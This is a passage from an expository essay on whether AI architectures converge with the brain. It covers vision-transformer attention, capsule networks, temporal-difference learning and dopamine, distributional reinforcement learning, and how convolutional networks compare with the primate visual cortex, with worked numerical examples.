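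If training gives similar patches similar queries and keys, similar patches will have high scores with each other. In a picture with two red patches and one green one, for example, patches of the same colour might score 3 (including each patch with itself) and patches of different colours 0. After the softmax, each red patch puts 49% of its weight on itself, 49% on the other red patch and 2% on the green one. Averaging with these weights keeps the red patches alike and the green one separate. Across all three patches, the green one receives a total weight of 0.96, slightly less than the 1.02 that each red patch receives, though a person glancing at the picture would probably notice the green patch first.

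In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), Paria Mehrani and John Tsotsos tested whether self-attention works like human visual attention. They argued from its formula that self-attention is a kind of relaxation labelling, an older computer vision method in which each element of a picture adjusts its label to fit the labels of related elements. When they showed a family of vision transformers pictures of simple figures, the attention modules grouped the figures by features such as colour. They also gave the models displays with one item that differed from the rest. People tend to attend to the odd item, and computer models of salience, which estimate what stands out in a picture, tend to pick it too. The transformers' modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background.

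Mehrani and Tsotsos concluded that these modules organise the picture by similarity and do not perform attention. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of definitions, because the modules could have picked out the odd items and did not. The modules may instead share a different job with human vision, the grouping of similar elements, which psychologists have studied for about a century. To establish that, researchers would have to show that the modules also follow other regularities of human grouping, such as grouping by closeness or by continuous contours.

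The finding does not necessarily extend to other uses of the same formula. Queries and keys come from separate learned weights, so training could in principle make unlike items score highly. The experiment with odd items also tested attention that a stimulus attracts by itself. People can also direct their attention according to a goal, as when they search for a lost object, and the translation decoder is closer to that case because its scores depend on what it has already written. Mehrani and Tsotsos point out that human attention uses signals travelling back from later brain areas to earlier ones, whereas vision transformers process a picture in one forward direction. Their negative answer is therefore most secure for vision transformers. For language models, the parallel that *Brain-AI convergence* proposes between attention in transformers and the neocortex still needs its own functional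 test.

### Capsules and the missing parse tree

Capsule networks draw on a more specific idea from accounts of human vision. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, 2017) assumes that the visual system builds something like a parse tree each time the eyes settle on a point. Just as a parse tree in grammar divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words, the visual one would divide a face into eyes, a nose and a mouth, each with its own position and orientation relative to the whole.

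Ordinary convolutional networks summarise nearby responses by pooling, which discards some information about exactly where each part is. Such a network might therefore still classify an image as a face when the features are rearranged. Sabour and colleagues replaced single units with capsules, which are groups of units whose activities together form a vector that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents how likely it is that a part or object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant.

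Each capsule for a part predicts what every candidate whole would look like if the part belonged to it. The network then sends the part's output mainly to the whole whose other parts make matching predictions, which Sabour and colleagues call routing by agreement. Suppose a nose and a mouth each split their output evenly between a face and a house, the two candidates in a toy network. Both predict the arrow (3, 0) for the face, but for the house the nose predicts (3, 0) and the mouth (−3, 0). The face's inputs add up to an arrow of length 3, and the house's cancel out. A formula then squashes each length L to a value below 1:

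squashed length = L² ÷ (1 + L²)

The face's output is 9/10, or 0.9, and the house's is 0. To measure agreement, the network multiplies each part's prediction for a whole by that whole's output, which gives 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the face and 0 for the house. A softmax turns these scores into new shares, so both parts now send about 94% of their output to the face. Repeating the step strengthens the assignment further. If this worked at every level, the strong connections would form a parse tree for each picture.

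The first capsule network, CapsNet, did very well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and was much better than a convolutional network at recognising overlapping digits. When the researchers altered one number in a digit's capsule and reconstructed the image, the strokes became thicker or more slanted, so some of the numbers represented properties of the digit. But none of this showed that the network broke a digit down into parts. With only two layers of capsules, it could at most have built a tree with one level of parts.

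In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues looked directly for parse trees in CapsNets and concluded that there are none. They also showed, by mathematical argument and by experiment, that the signals used to adjust the weights fade during training, which leaves many capsules contributing little. The squashing formula suggests how a weak capsule could get stuck. It turns an arrow of length 0.1 into one of about 0.01, so a capsule that starts out weak has little effect on the answer, and training changes it little. The researchers think this failure explains why nobody had managed to make CapsNets work on larger and more varied collections of pictures, and they doubt that anyone will.

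According to Ireson-Paine, McDermott also mocked the mistake of treating the discovery of what is wrong with version I of a program as if it were the same as writing version II. The work on capsules partly resembles this mistake. Sabour and colleagues had a reasonable complaint about pooling and described a mechanism that ought to fix it. Good scores on digits then made it easy to believe that the mechanism worked as described.

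The test shows that the description of an architecture is not enough to establish what a trained network does, and the same caution applies to architectures designed to contain a global workspace. It does not rule out parse trees in capsule networks of a different design. It also does not show whether human vision uses parse trees, since it examined a network that failed to build them. Even if CapsNet had built parse trees, they would have been weak evidence about people, because its designers intended it to build them.

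### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, also has roots in psychology. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to respond to a bell that regularly came before food. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from such pairings in proportion to how much the outcome surprises them. This explains why an animal that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light later added to the bell, an effect called blocking. But their model treats each pairing as a single event, so it doesn't describe how expectations change from one moment to the next.

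Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and also to build machines that learn. In TD learning, a system gives each situation, or state, a value V that estimates the reward still to come. On moving from state s to state s′ and receiving a reward r, it calculates an error δ and adjusts the old value:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

The discount γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α, which is unrelated to the attention weights, sets how fast the system learns. Suppose an animal values the sound of a bell at 0.5 and the light that follows it at 0.9, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. No food has arrived yet, so r is 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, and the value of the bell rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.531. The system has used a later prediction to correct an earlier one before any food appeared.

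TD learning came before the related findings about the brain, and how much it owes to studies of animals is open to argument. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, compares two publications by Sutton and Barto on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. They drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used TD learning, whose logic Sutton had worked out in the meantime. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a powerful source of the idea, the pair might have found the algorithm in 1981. He concludes that studies of animal learning inspired it only "in a fairly weak sense", and that the key step was clarifying the engineering problem.

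### Dopamine as an error signal

Those facts came from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine in many other areas. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the error δ with these recordings, made in monkeys that received juice. The table gives TD learning's errors for γ = 1, a reward of 1, and a cue that the monkey has learned predicts the reward.

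| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | Error δ | Response of dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst of firing |
| The cue appears unexpectedly | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | burst of firing |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | little change |
| The expected juice does not arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | pause in firing |

A signal that only registered reward would respond to the juice every time. The pause when the juice doesn't arrive is especially informative, because the cells can react to its absence only if their signal reflects some prediction of when it should come.

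The match is use-novel, since Sutton and Barto did not use dopamine recordings to build their algorithm. The algorithm and the recordings are still connected, because Sutton and Barto had tried to fit the behaviour of animals in conditioning experiments, and dopamine neurons help to produce that behaviour. Someone who knew that TD learning described conditioning well might have expected to find something like its error in the brain. But the behaviour did not require one group of cells to signal that error with the right sign at the right moment, so the match is good evidence beyond the fit to behaviour.

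The match between dopamine activity and the algorithm could still be a by-product of learning, with no effect on it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats with a version of the blocking experiment. They used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons just as a fully expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would otherwise have mostly ignored. This artificial error signal had the effect that a real error should have, so the cells matched the algorithm in their influence on learning as well as in their activity.

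Floridi and Nobre warn that neuroscientists sometimes track the variables of reinforcement-learning models in the brain as if the brain were actually running the mathematics. The warning is fair, but the case for dopamine requires only that neurons do the same job as the algorithm's error, not that they compute a formula symbol by symbol. Even the claim that they do the same job might be true at one level of description and false at a finer one, as Block's multiplier, which works by repeated addition, illustrates.

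### A game-playing method found in mice

The standard TD error concerns the average reward to come. An average of 5 could mean a guaranteed 5, or an equal chance of 0 and 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos trained programs to learn the whole distribution of possible rewards, which improved their play on Atari video games. Dabney and a group of computer scientists and neuroscientists then asked whether dopamine neurons do something similar, and published their findings in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020).

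In their version, many units predict the same reward but react differently to good and bad surprises. With an equal chance of 0 and 10, a unit that learns equally fast from both settles at 5. A unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles where the two pulls balance:

3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5

The opposite unit, which learns three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, settles at 2.5. Together, the values of the optimistic and pessimistic units show how spread out the rewards are, which a single average cannot show.

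For a brain, this implies that the rewards that count as disappointing should differ from one dopamine neuron to another. Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings from an earlier experiment, in which thirsty mice received one of seven amounts of water at random. Each cell had a reversal point, an amount above which it fired more than usual and below which it fired less. If every cell signalled the same average error, the reversal points would be the same apart from noise, but they differed from cell to cell. Cells with high reversal points also responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. Dabney and colleagues could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the cells' responses.

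This was a severe test in Mayo's sense. If the cells had differed only at random, their reversal points would have varied but would have had no particular relation to how the cells reacted to good and bad surprises. The history also makes this match better evidence than the original one. The designers wanted higher scores in games and took the distributional idea from mathematics and engineering, and the mouse recordings could not have influenced the 2017 programs. However, Dabney helped invent the method before he helped find it in the brain, so the team knew in advance what pattern to look for.

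Adam Lowet and colleagues, from a laboratory that had supplied the recordings, reported in 2025 that neurons in the mouse striatum represent how variable a reward is as well as its average size. The striatum receives much of the brain's dopamine. When the researchers destroyed this dopamine input, the representation of variability became disorganised, but the representation of the average survived. This ablation result links the dopamine signal to representing variability, which distinguishes the newer algorithm from the older one.

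Gershman suggests that engineers use this kind of agreement as a guide. If they propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for anyone who wants intelligence like ours. He calls convergence neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and his example of noisy neurons shows one difficulty. Researchers have suggested that the noise helps the brain explore, sample from probability distributions or escape poor solutions, but those suggestions mostly come from engineering. If neuroscientists get their hypotheses from AI, they will tend to find AI methods in the brain and may overlook methods that engineers have not yet invented.

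### The challenge to the dopamine theory

The strongest challenge to the TD account came from Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). TD learning estimates how much reward will follow a cue. Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals also look back from a reward and work out what preceded it. These forward and backward estimates can differ. If food follows all ten rings of a bell but also arrives 30 times without one, the bell predicts food perfectly, yet only a quarter of the food deliveries had a bell before them. On their account, dopamine signals whether an event is meaningful enough that the animal should learn its causes.

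The theories often predict similar dopamine signals, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed experiments in which the predictions differ. In one, mice received drops of sweetened water at unpredictable times. Simple TD learning predicts that the dopamine response to each drop will stay constant or shrink as the mice come to expect rewards in that setting. The causal theory predicts that it will grow, and it did. The researchers concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors. A defender of TD learning could answer that the mice have to learn that the sound of a drop signals reward, which could also make the response grow.

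Lechen Qian and colleagues, a team that included Gershman, replied with an experiment on extra rewards in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour predicted water. When the researchers then added unannounced water between trials, the dopamine response to the odour and the mice's anticipatory licking both fell. When a different odour announced the extra water, neither fell. The looking-back theory has trouble explaining this difference, because in both cases a smaller share of the rewards follows the original odour. TD learning can explain it. Unannounced water makes the mouse expect some reward at any time. If that background expectation rises from 0 to 0.4, a cue worth 1 raises the expectation by only 0.6. Announced water raises the value of its own odour and does not change the background expectation.

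TD learning explains these results only with a suitable description of the states the animal distinguishes, particularly between trials. Modellers who choose that description after seeing the data have a good deal of freedom, so they risk the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober describe. Qian and colleagues partly answered this worry by training recurrent networks with TD learning. The networks developed state descriptions similar to the best one the researchers had made by hand.

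The dispute continues. Eric Garr and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they weakened the link between one cue and its own particular reward in rats, dopamine responses changed in ways that a standard reinforcement-learning model does not easily explain. A causal model explained the changes better. The experiments differ in species, rewards and the exact models compared, so neither result refutes the other. The evidence that dopamine neurons behave like an error signal in ordinary conditioning remains strong, but it is now less certain that TD learning describes how the signal is produced. The rival theories also reproduce the classic pattern of bursts and pauses, so recording it again in simple conditioning experiments would hardly help to choose between them.

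TD learning began with a borrowed idea, and there is a good, though contested, case that it shares a function with part of the brain. Capsule networks also began with an idea about the mind, but the finished network lacked the parse trees. A borrowed origin neither establishes nor rules out shared function. It matters mainly for deciding which later matches count as surprising.

### When engineers invent the same thing

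Engineers often arrive at similar components in different projects, which can look like convergence too. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of network design that different research groups introduced three to five times, in different areas of application. Spiro counts five inventions each of attention, normalisation (keeping activity within a steady range) and gating (controlling what information passes on). Spiro compares these with the repeated evolution of camera eyes, and argues that similar computational challenges leave only a few workable solutions.

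Spiro acknowledges that biological lineages do not communicate, while AI researchers read work from other areas, go to the same conferences and share drafts. He therefore describes his counts as upper bounds. He also applies a stricter rule, which requires two inventions to come from different areas and have no authors in common. Attention still has four origins by this rule, in language, images, video and systems that combine several kinds of data. But the rule does not exclude borrowing between areas, because a researcher who works on video can read a paper about translation without having co-written it.

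Bahdanau and colleagues' translation paper cites Alex Graves, who in 2013 had published a similar way of aligning outputs with inputs for a network that generated handwriting. Later designers could read both papers. If four teams adopted attention after reading about it, their four uses share one origin, like the 40 networks that descend from a single downloaded model.

Spiro also calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times more intense in AI than in biology, and takes this figure as a measure of how much directed search speeds up discovery. But the calculation compares about 20 major research groups with millions of species, so the small number of groups accounts for much of the figure. Communication between groups would also raise it, and the calculation cannot separate that effect from the effect of directed search.

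Some repeated inventions may still be independent. Bahdanau has described attention as a nearly obvious idea that became practical once graphics chips were fast enough. If he is right, several groups could have reached it separately, and the repetition would show that attention is a natural solution for people building networks on that hardware. That would still be evidence about what works in machines, so to connect attention with brains, researchers would need to find a match that engineers had not used as a guide, as they did for the distributional code in mice.

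## Convolutional networks and the primate visual cortex

Engineers copied the design of convolutional networks from the brain, but the networks' weights come from training. Neuroscientists have compared these networks with brains more thoroughly than they have any other kind of network. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Many cells in IT respond to complex objects such as faces, and keep responding when the object moves or changes size.

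### From cat cells to AlexNet

In the middle of the twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel found two main types of cell in V1 of cats. A simple cell fires most for a bar of light or dark at one place and one angle, and its response weakens as the bar tilts away from that angle. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but responds just as strongly to a bar at any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different places.

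Fukushima's Neocognitron turned this proposal into a working model. Each S-cell applies a small grid of weights to one location in the picture, and all the S-cells in a group use the same grid. Each C-cell, named after the complex cells, combines the outputs of several S-cells from one group. Fukushima fed the C-cells' outputs into another layer of S-cells and repeated this pair of layers several times, so the model imitated the whole ventral stream and not just V1. Its weights changed as it processed more unlabelled pictures.

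Neuroscientists later built similar networks as theories of the brain. One of the best known, HMAX, took many of its settings from the physiological literature. Engineers mainly wanted networks that worked. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 the eight-layer AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a challenge in which programs learn from over a million labelled photographs to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Lindsay takes AlexNet's success to show that the features neuroscientists had found could support vision, given suitable data and learning algorithms. She adds that engineers have since varied the design to raise scores, and that resemblance to biology has not been a driving factor. Most of the later refinements are therefore not copied from biology, though the basic plan is.

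### Convolution and pooling on a small grid

Suppose a picture has 5 × 5 pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, with a bright patch in the upper right. The filter is a 2 × 2 grid of weights, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right column. The network lays the filter over the four pixels in the top left corner, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds up the results. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time and repeats the calculation at every position. This operation is convolution, and the grid of results is a feature map.

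| Picture | After the filter | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 2 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | | |

The feature map contains a 2 wherever the filter sits fully on the edge between dark and bright. At the patch's lower corner, only one of the two rows contains an edge, so the total is 1. An edge from bright to dark would give a negative total, which the nonlinear step would turn into zero.

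Max-pooling divides the feature map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each. If the patch began one pixel further to the right, the 2s and the 1 would move to the last column of the feature map, but the pooled grid would stay the same. If it began one pixel further to the left, the pooled grid would change. The output of pooling therefore stays the same under some small shifts, much as a complex cell's response does.

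The filter uses the same four weights at all 16 positions. With separate weights for each position, the layer would need 64. A real layer has many filters, each producing a feature map, and the next layer's filters combine all of these maps, which lets its units respond to combinations of edges such as corners. Those units also depend on a larger area of the picture. In this example, each pooled number depends on 3 × 3 pixels, and a second 2 × 2 filter applied to the pooled grid would depend on all 25.

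The design explains some of a network's resemblance to the visual system and leaves the rest to training.

| Feature of the network | Counterpart in the visual system | How the network got it |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit sees one small patch | Simple cells | Designers copied it |
| Pooling over neighbouring positions | Complex cells | Designers copied it |
| Several similar stages in sequence | V1, V2, V4 and IT | Designers copied it |
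| Identical weights at every position | An approximation at best | Designers chose it |
| Later units cover more of the picture | Later areas do the same | It follows from the stacking |
| First-layer filters for oriented edges | Simple cells' preferred angles | Training |
| Later units that respond to parts of objects or to faces | Preferences of cells in V4 and IT | Training |

Neuroscientists disagree about how closely convolutional networks copy the visual cortex. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a blog post by a critic of the comparison, calls weight sharing and feature maps crude approximations of the layout of visual cortex. The cortex has no obvious way to give cells in different places identical connections. But natural scenes have similar statistics everywhere in the visual field, so cells that learned separately could end up with similar weights,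 and weight sharing would then be a reasonable shortcut.

### The match that two groups found in 2014

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories, including animals, chairs and faces, each for a tenth of a second. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared on randomly chosen natural backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the object's identity.

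The researchers gave the same pictures to thousands of convolutional networks. They predicted each IT site's responses from a weighted mix of a network's output units and tested the predictions on new pictures. A neuron's response varies slightly each time the same picture is shown, and no model can predict that part, so they scored each network only on the rest, the explainable variation. If 80% of a neuron's variation is repeatable and a model predicts 40% of the total, the model has captured half of the explainable variation.

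Networks that categorised objects more accurately also better predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 among 2,043 that a search procedure had chosen for accuracy. The search never used the brain recordings, but its most accurate networks predicted IT responses as well as networks the researchers had selected for predicting them.

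Yamins and colleagues then searched for a more accurate network, using different objects, categories and backgrounds from those in the test. They found a four-layer network that categorised the test objects as accurately as was possible from the responses of the recorded IT cells. Its top layer captured 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, almost twice as much as the best of the earlier models they tested. The layer below captured 51.7% of the explainable variation in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier model.

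The V4 result is more telling than the IT result. A network that sorts objects into categories might resemble IT just because IT also carries information about categories. To test this, the researchers built an idealised model that was given the category of every object. It predicted IT better than chance but much less well than the network did, and models of this kind predicted essentially nothing in V4. The network's ability to categorise objects therefore does not by itself explain why its third layer matched V4. That layer had no goal of its own beyond passing something useful to the layer above.

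These networks acquired their abilities in an unusual way. The search adjusted 57 settings, including the number of layers, the type of pooling and the range from which individual filter weights were randomly drawn. It therefore mostly selected designs for their success at the task, which resembles evolution more than learning. This means that a network's architecture can reflect the demands of the task as well as the ideas its designers copied.

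Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with brain scans of people and cell recordings from monkeys by looking at which pairs of pictures each system treated as similar. IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces. No model trained without category labels reproduced these groupings. AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled images, came closest, and its match to human IT improved from the early layers to the late ones.

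No layer of AlexNet reached the noise ceiling, the best score any model could be expected to get given the variation between people. To reach it, the researchers trained extra classifiers on AlexNet's features to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They then weighted these classifiers and the network's layers to fit IT. They tested the result on separate pictures, but they chose those three divisions because IT was known to emphasise them, so the complete fit is an accommodation. The improvement in AlexNet's match to IT from layer to layer is better evidence, because nobody had adjusted the network to produce it.

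In Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle*, Daniel Bear, a researcher in Yamins's group, says the correspondence is "not entirely a coincidence, because one directly inspired the other", though he finds it remarkable that the match is so good. He suggests that recognising objects was very important to animals' survival, and that engineers trying to match animals' ability may have arrived at essentially the same solution. Bear's explanation includes both design inspiration and convergence, and researchers have tried to measure how much each contributes.

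### What an untrained network already matches

An untrained control network still has local filters, pooling and several stages. Yamins and Nayebi note that such networks often predict neurons' responses well above chance, though typically less well than trained ones.

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner made a strong case for the architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025) by comparing dozens of untrained networks with brain recordings from monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional designs matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained models. These designs shrink the image through pooling while greatly increasing the number of feature maps. A wider network gives the fitting procedure more features to choose from, but widening did little for other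 kinds of architecture, so the convolutional structure must contribute too. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, agree that structure alone can help to explain the match.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes networks with random weights that matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for resembling the brain, so the result shows how much architecture alone can do but is not evidence of convergence.

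An untrained network can even appear to match V1 better than a trained one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared how networks and human V1 arrange the same pictures. With pictures 224 pixels wide, the correlation with V1 was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for one trained by backpropagation. But the trained network was trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, and at that size the two did not differ. The paper therefore does not conclude that training damages early layers. Both correlations are also very low, so neither network matched V1 well.

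Training matters more for the higher areas, and for whether a network's layers match the brain's areas in the right order. *Brain hierarchy score* tested 29 networks for this ordering and found that replacing the trained weights with random ones generally made the ordering worse. In AlexNet, the later layers were affected most, and they matched higher visual areas less well. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* found that networks with random weights fitted V2 cells less well than networks with learned weights.

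*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* adds that whether a network's layers follow the order of the brain's visual areas depends on its training task. Most of the trained networks matched V4 best at a later layer than the one that best matched V1, as the order of the areas in the brain would suggest. An untrained network matched both areas best at the same layer, as did networks trained to find two-dimensional edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. All of these networks shared an architecture, so the difference must come from what they were trained to do.

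### Different networks, similar scores

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured on the same scale how much training and fitting each contribute to a network's match with the brain. Fitting means giving some of a network's features more weight than others to match the brain's responses as closely as possible. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 pictures and compared the responses in IT with those of nine convolutional networks of between 8 and 201 layers. The table gives the average share of explainable variation that the networks captured.

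| | Without fitting within layers | With fitting within layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | about 20% | 48% |

Training therefore adds about 8 percentage points by one comparison and 27 by the other. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives the networks features that IT uses, but not in the same proportions. They illustrate this with two imaginary networks that have both learned edge filters. One has about equally many filters for each angle, and the other uses most of its units for a single angle. The networks have the same kinds of feature but would make very different predictions about which pictures evoke similar responses in V1.

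Deeper networks did not predict responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the human participants did, and three predicted people's responses about as well as other people's responses could. Storrs and colleagues infer that the networks' shared design, successive stages of local nonlinear filters copied from the visual cortex, matters more than their differences.

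In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues extended the comparison to 224 models, including transformers, which don't have the convolutional design. Models with different architectures and objectives predicted high-level visual cortex about equally well when other factors were the same, and the training images made the largest difference. If very different designs match the brain equally well, the design copied from the brain can't be essential to the match, which favours convergence. But the models' representations clearly varied, so the researchers suspected that the standard comparison methods are too flexible to tell them apart.

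*Alignment between Brains and AI* grouped models by their pattern of matches across 180 regions of the cortex and reported that older convolutional networks such as VGG formed a small cluster of their own. Two models could therefore have the same average score and still match the brain in different places.

### What training can take credit for

Task pressure best explains the parts of the resemblance that depend on training and that nobody built in. These include the match between middle layers and V4, the order in which layers correspond to areas, and a substantial part of the fit to IT. The groupings by category that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found are weaker evidence, because people wrote ImageNet's labels. But networks that learn without labels have since become good models of IT too, so human labels can't explain the whole match.

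Copying also makes it hard to tell how much the task shaped the architecture. Local wiring and successive stages probably evolved because they help animals see, and engineers kept them because they help networks classify pictures. Engineers might have arrived at the same features even if Fukushima had not copied them.

All these scores compare activity, so they don't show whether a layer does the same job as a brain area. Lindsay describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Researchers used a network to design pictures that should make particular neurons fire more than they normally do. The pictures had this effect, although they looked unnatural and were unlike those the network was trained on. This suggests that the network had captured something about how those neurons respond to pictures, though the experiment did not test what the neurons' activity does for the rest of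 the brain.

The comparison also covers only the early part of the brain's response to a picture. Yamins and colleagues measured the neurons' activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Standard convolutional networks lack the brain's feedback from later areas to earlier ones, so Lindsay recommends showing pictures to animals and people very briefly when comparing them with these networks, to leave little time for feedback.

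### Whether prediction is the right test

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) made a well-known case against these comparisons in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They argue, among other things, that a good prediction does not show which features produced it. In photographs, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur, so a network that recognises fur could predict the activity of a brain area that responds to the outline. Researchers would have to separate the two, for example by filling a cat's outline with the skin of another animal. Tests of this kind have shown that the networks rely on texture.

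Bowers and colleagues also argue that these networks explain almost none of what psychologists have learned about vision from controlled experiments. Lindsay cites more mixed evidence, in which convolutional networks resembled biological vision on roughly half of a set of tests drawn from the psychology of vision. She also reports that noise and blur usually harm networks' accuracy more than people's, and that training on one type of noise does not protect a network against another.

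The journal published replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and argued that shared public benchmarks could include new kinds of test. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of one network is a reason to try another. Their point is a fair defence of using networks to study vision, but it gives less support to the argument from convergence, which requires networks to become brain-like without researchers rejecting the ones that don't.

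### Better recognition without a better match

The correlation between accuracy and fit was the most direct evidence that task pressure makes networks brain-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the correlation no longer holds for the most accurate networks. Among the best-matching models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that scores networks on neural and behavioural data, fit to IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the models explained about half of the neural variation. Fit then fell as accuracy rose further.

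Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks on recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four were more accurate. The networks' fit to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) again rose with accuracy up to a point and then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

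Researchers also compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. In an online game, people marked the regions that helped them identify an object, and the researchers worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network explained about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* had found a similar trade-off across 84 networks.

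*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) evaluated over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions and found that the match to neurons levelled off as networks and datasets grew, while the match to primates' behaviour kept improving. *Alignment between Brains and AI* reported a positive trend, but it used human brain data and a wide range of models, and alignment could still decline among the most accurate models despite the overall trend.

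A network's decisions can become more like a primate's without its internal processing becoming any more similar. The argument from convergence therefore needs more than success at a task, even a hard one, to establish that a network and a brain share a procedure.

Yamins and colleagues had made a more limited claim. They pointed out that any model that predicted IT perfectly would have to recognise objects well, because IT itself does. They found that networks that recognised objects well also predicted IT, but only within a class of biologically plausible networks. Many of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested are outside that class. Yet architecture does not seem to be the whole explanation, because among the more accurate networks, convolutional ones matched IT no better than transformers.

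Linsley and colleagues found no relation between network size and match to IT among the accurate networks. The contravariance principle does not rule out that a very large network can use solutions that a brain cannot, but if that explained the differences in match, the largest of these networks should match IT worst. The amount and variety of the training data did not explain the differences either.

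The task itself may be part of the answer. Up to a point, a network improves at ImageNet by learning to recognise objects, which animals also need to do. Further gains may come from learning peculiarities of the pictures and labels, such as watermarks, which animals have no need to learn. On this account, the network and the brain converge only while they face the same problem. This explanation fits the results but was proposed after them. To test it, researchers would need to make the recognition task harder in ways that matter to animals and see whether the match to IT starts rising again.

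Linsley and colleagues improved the match with a different method, training networks to classify objects while also relying on the regions of each picture that people had marked as important. These networks made more human-like decisions and predicted IT better, which suggests that the general approach still works. But the training included information about how people see, so the improvement is evidence that a network can learn human strategies, not that it would find them on its own.

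## Experiments that vary the task, the design and the training

Linsley and colleagues could only suggest why the most accurate vision networks match the brain less well, because the networks they compared differed in many ways at once. Researchers can learn more by changing one suspected cause of a similarity and keeping everything else the same. If networks develop a brain-like feature only when they have to perform a particular task, the task is probably responsible. The cause may instead be the wiring, the training data or the form the network's answer has to take.

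### Two small networks from 1988

When a person looks around a room, the image of a lamp moves across the retina even though the lamp stays where it is. To reach for the lamp, the brain has to combine two quantities:

direction from the head = position on the retina + direction of the eyes

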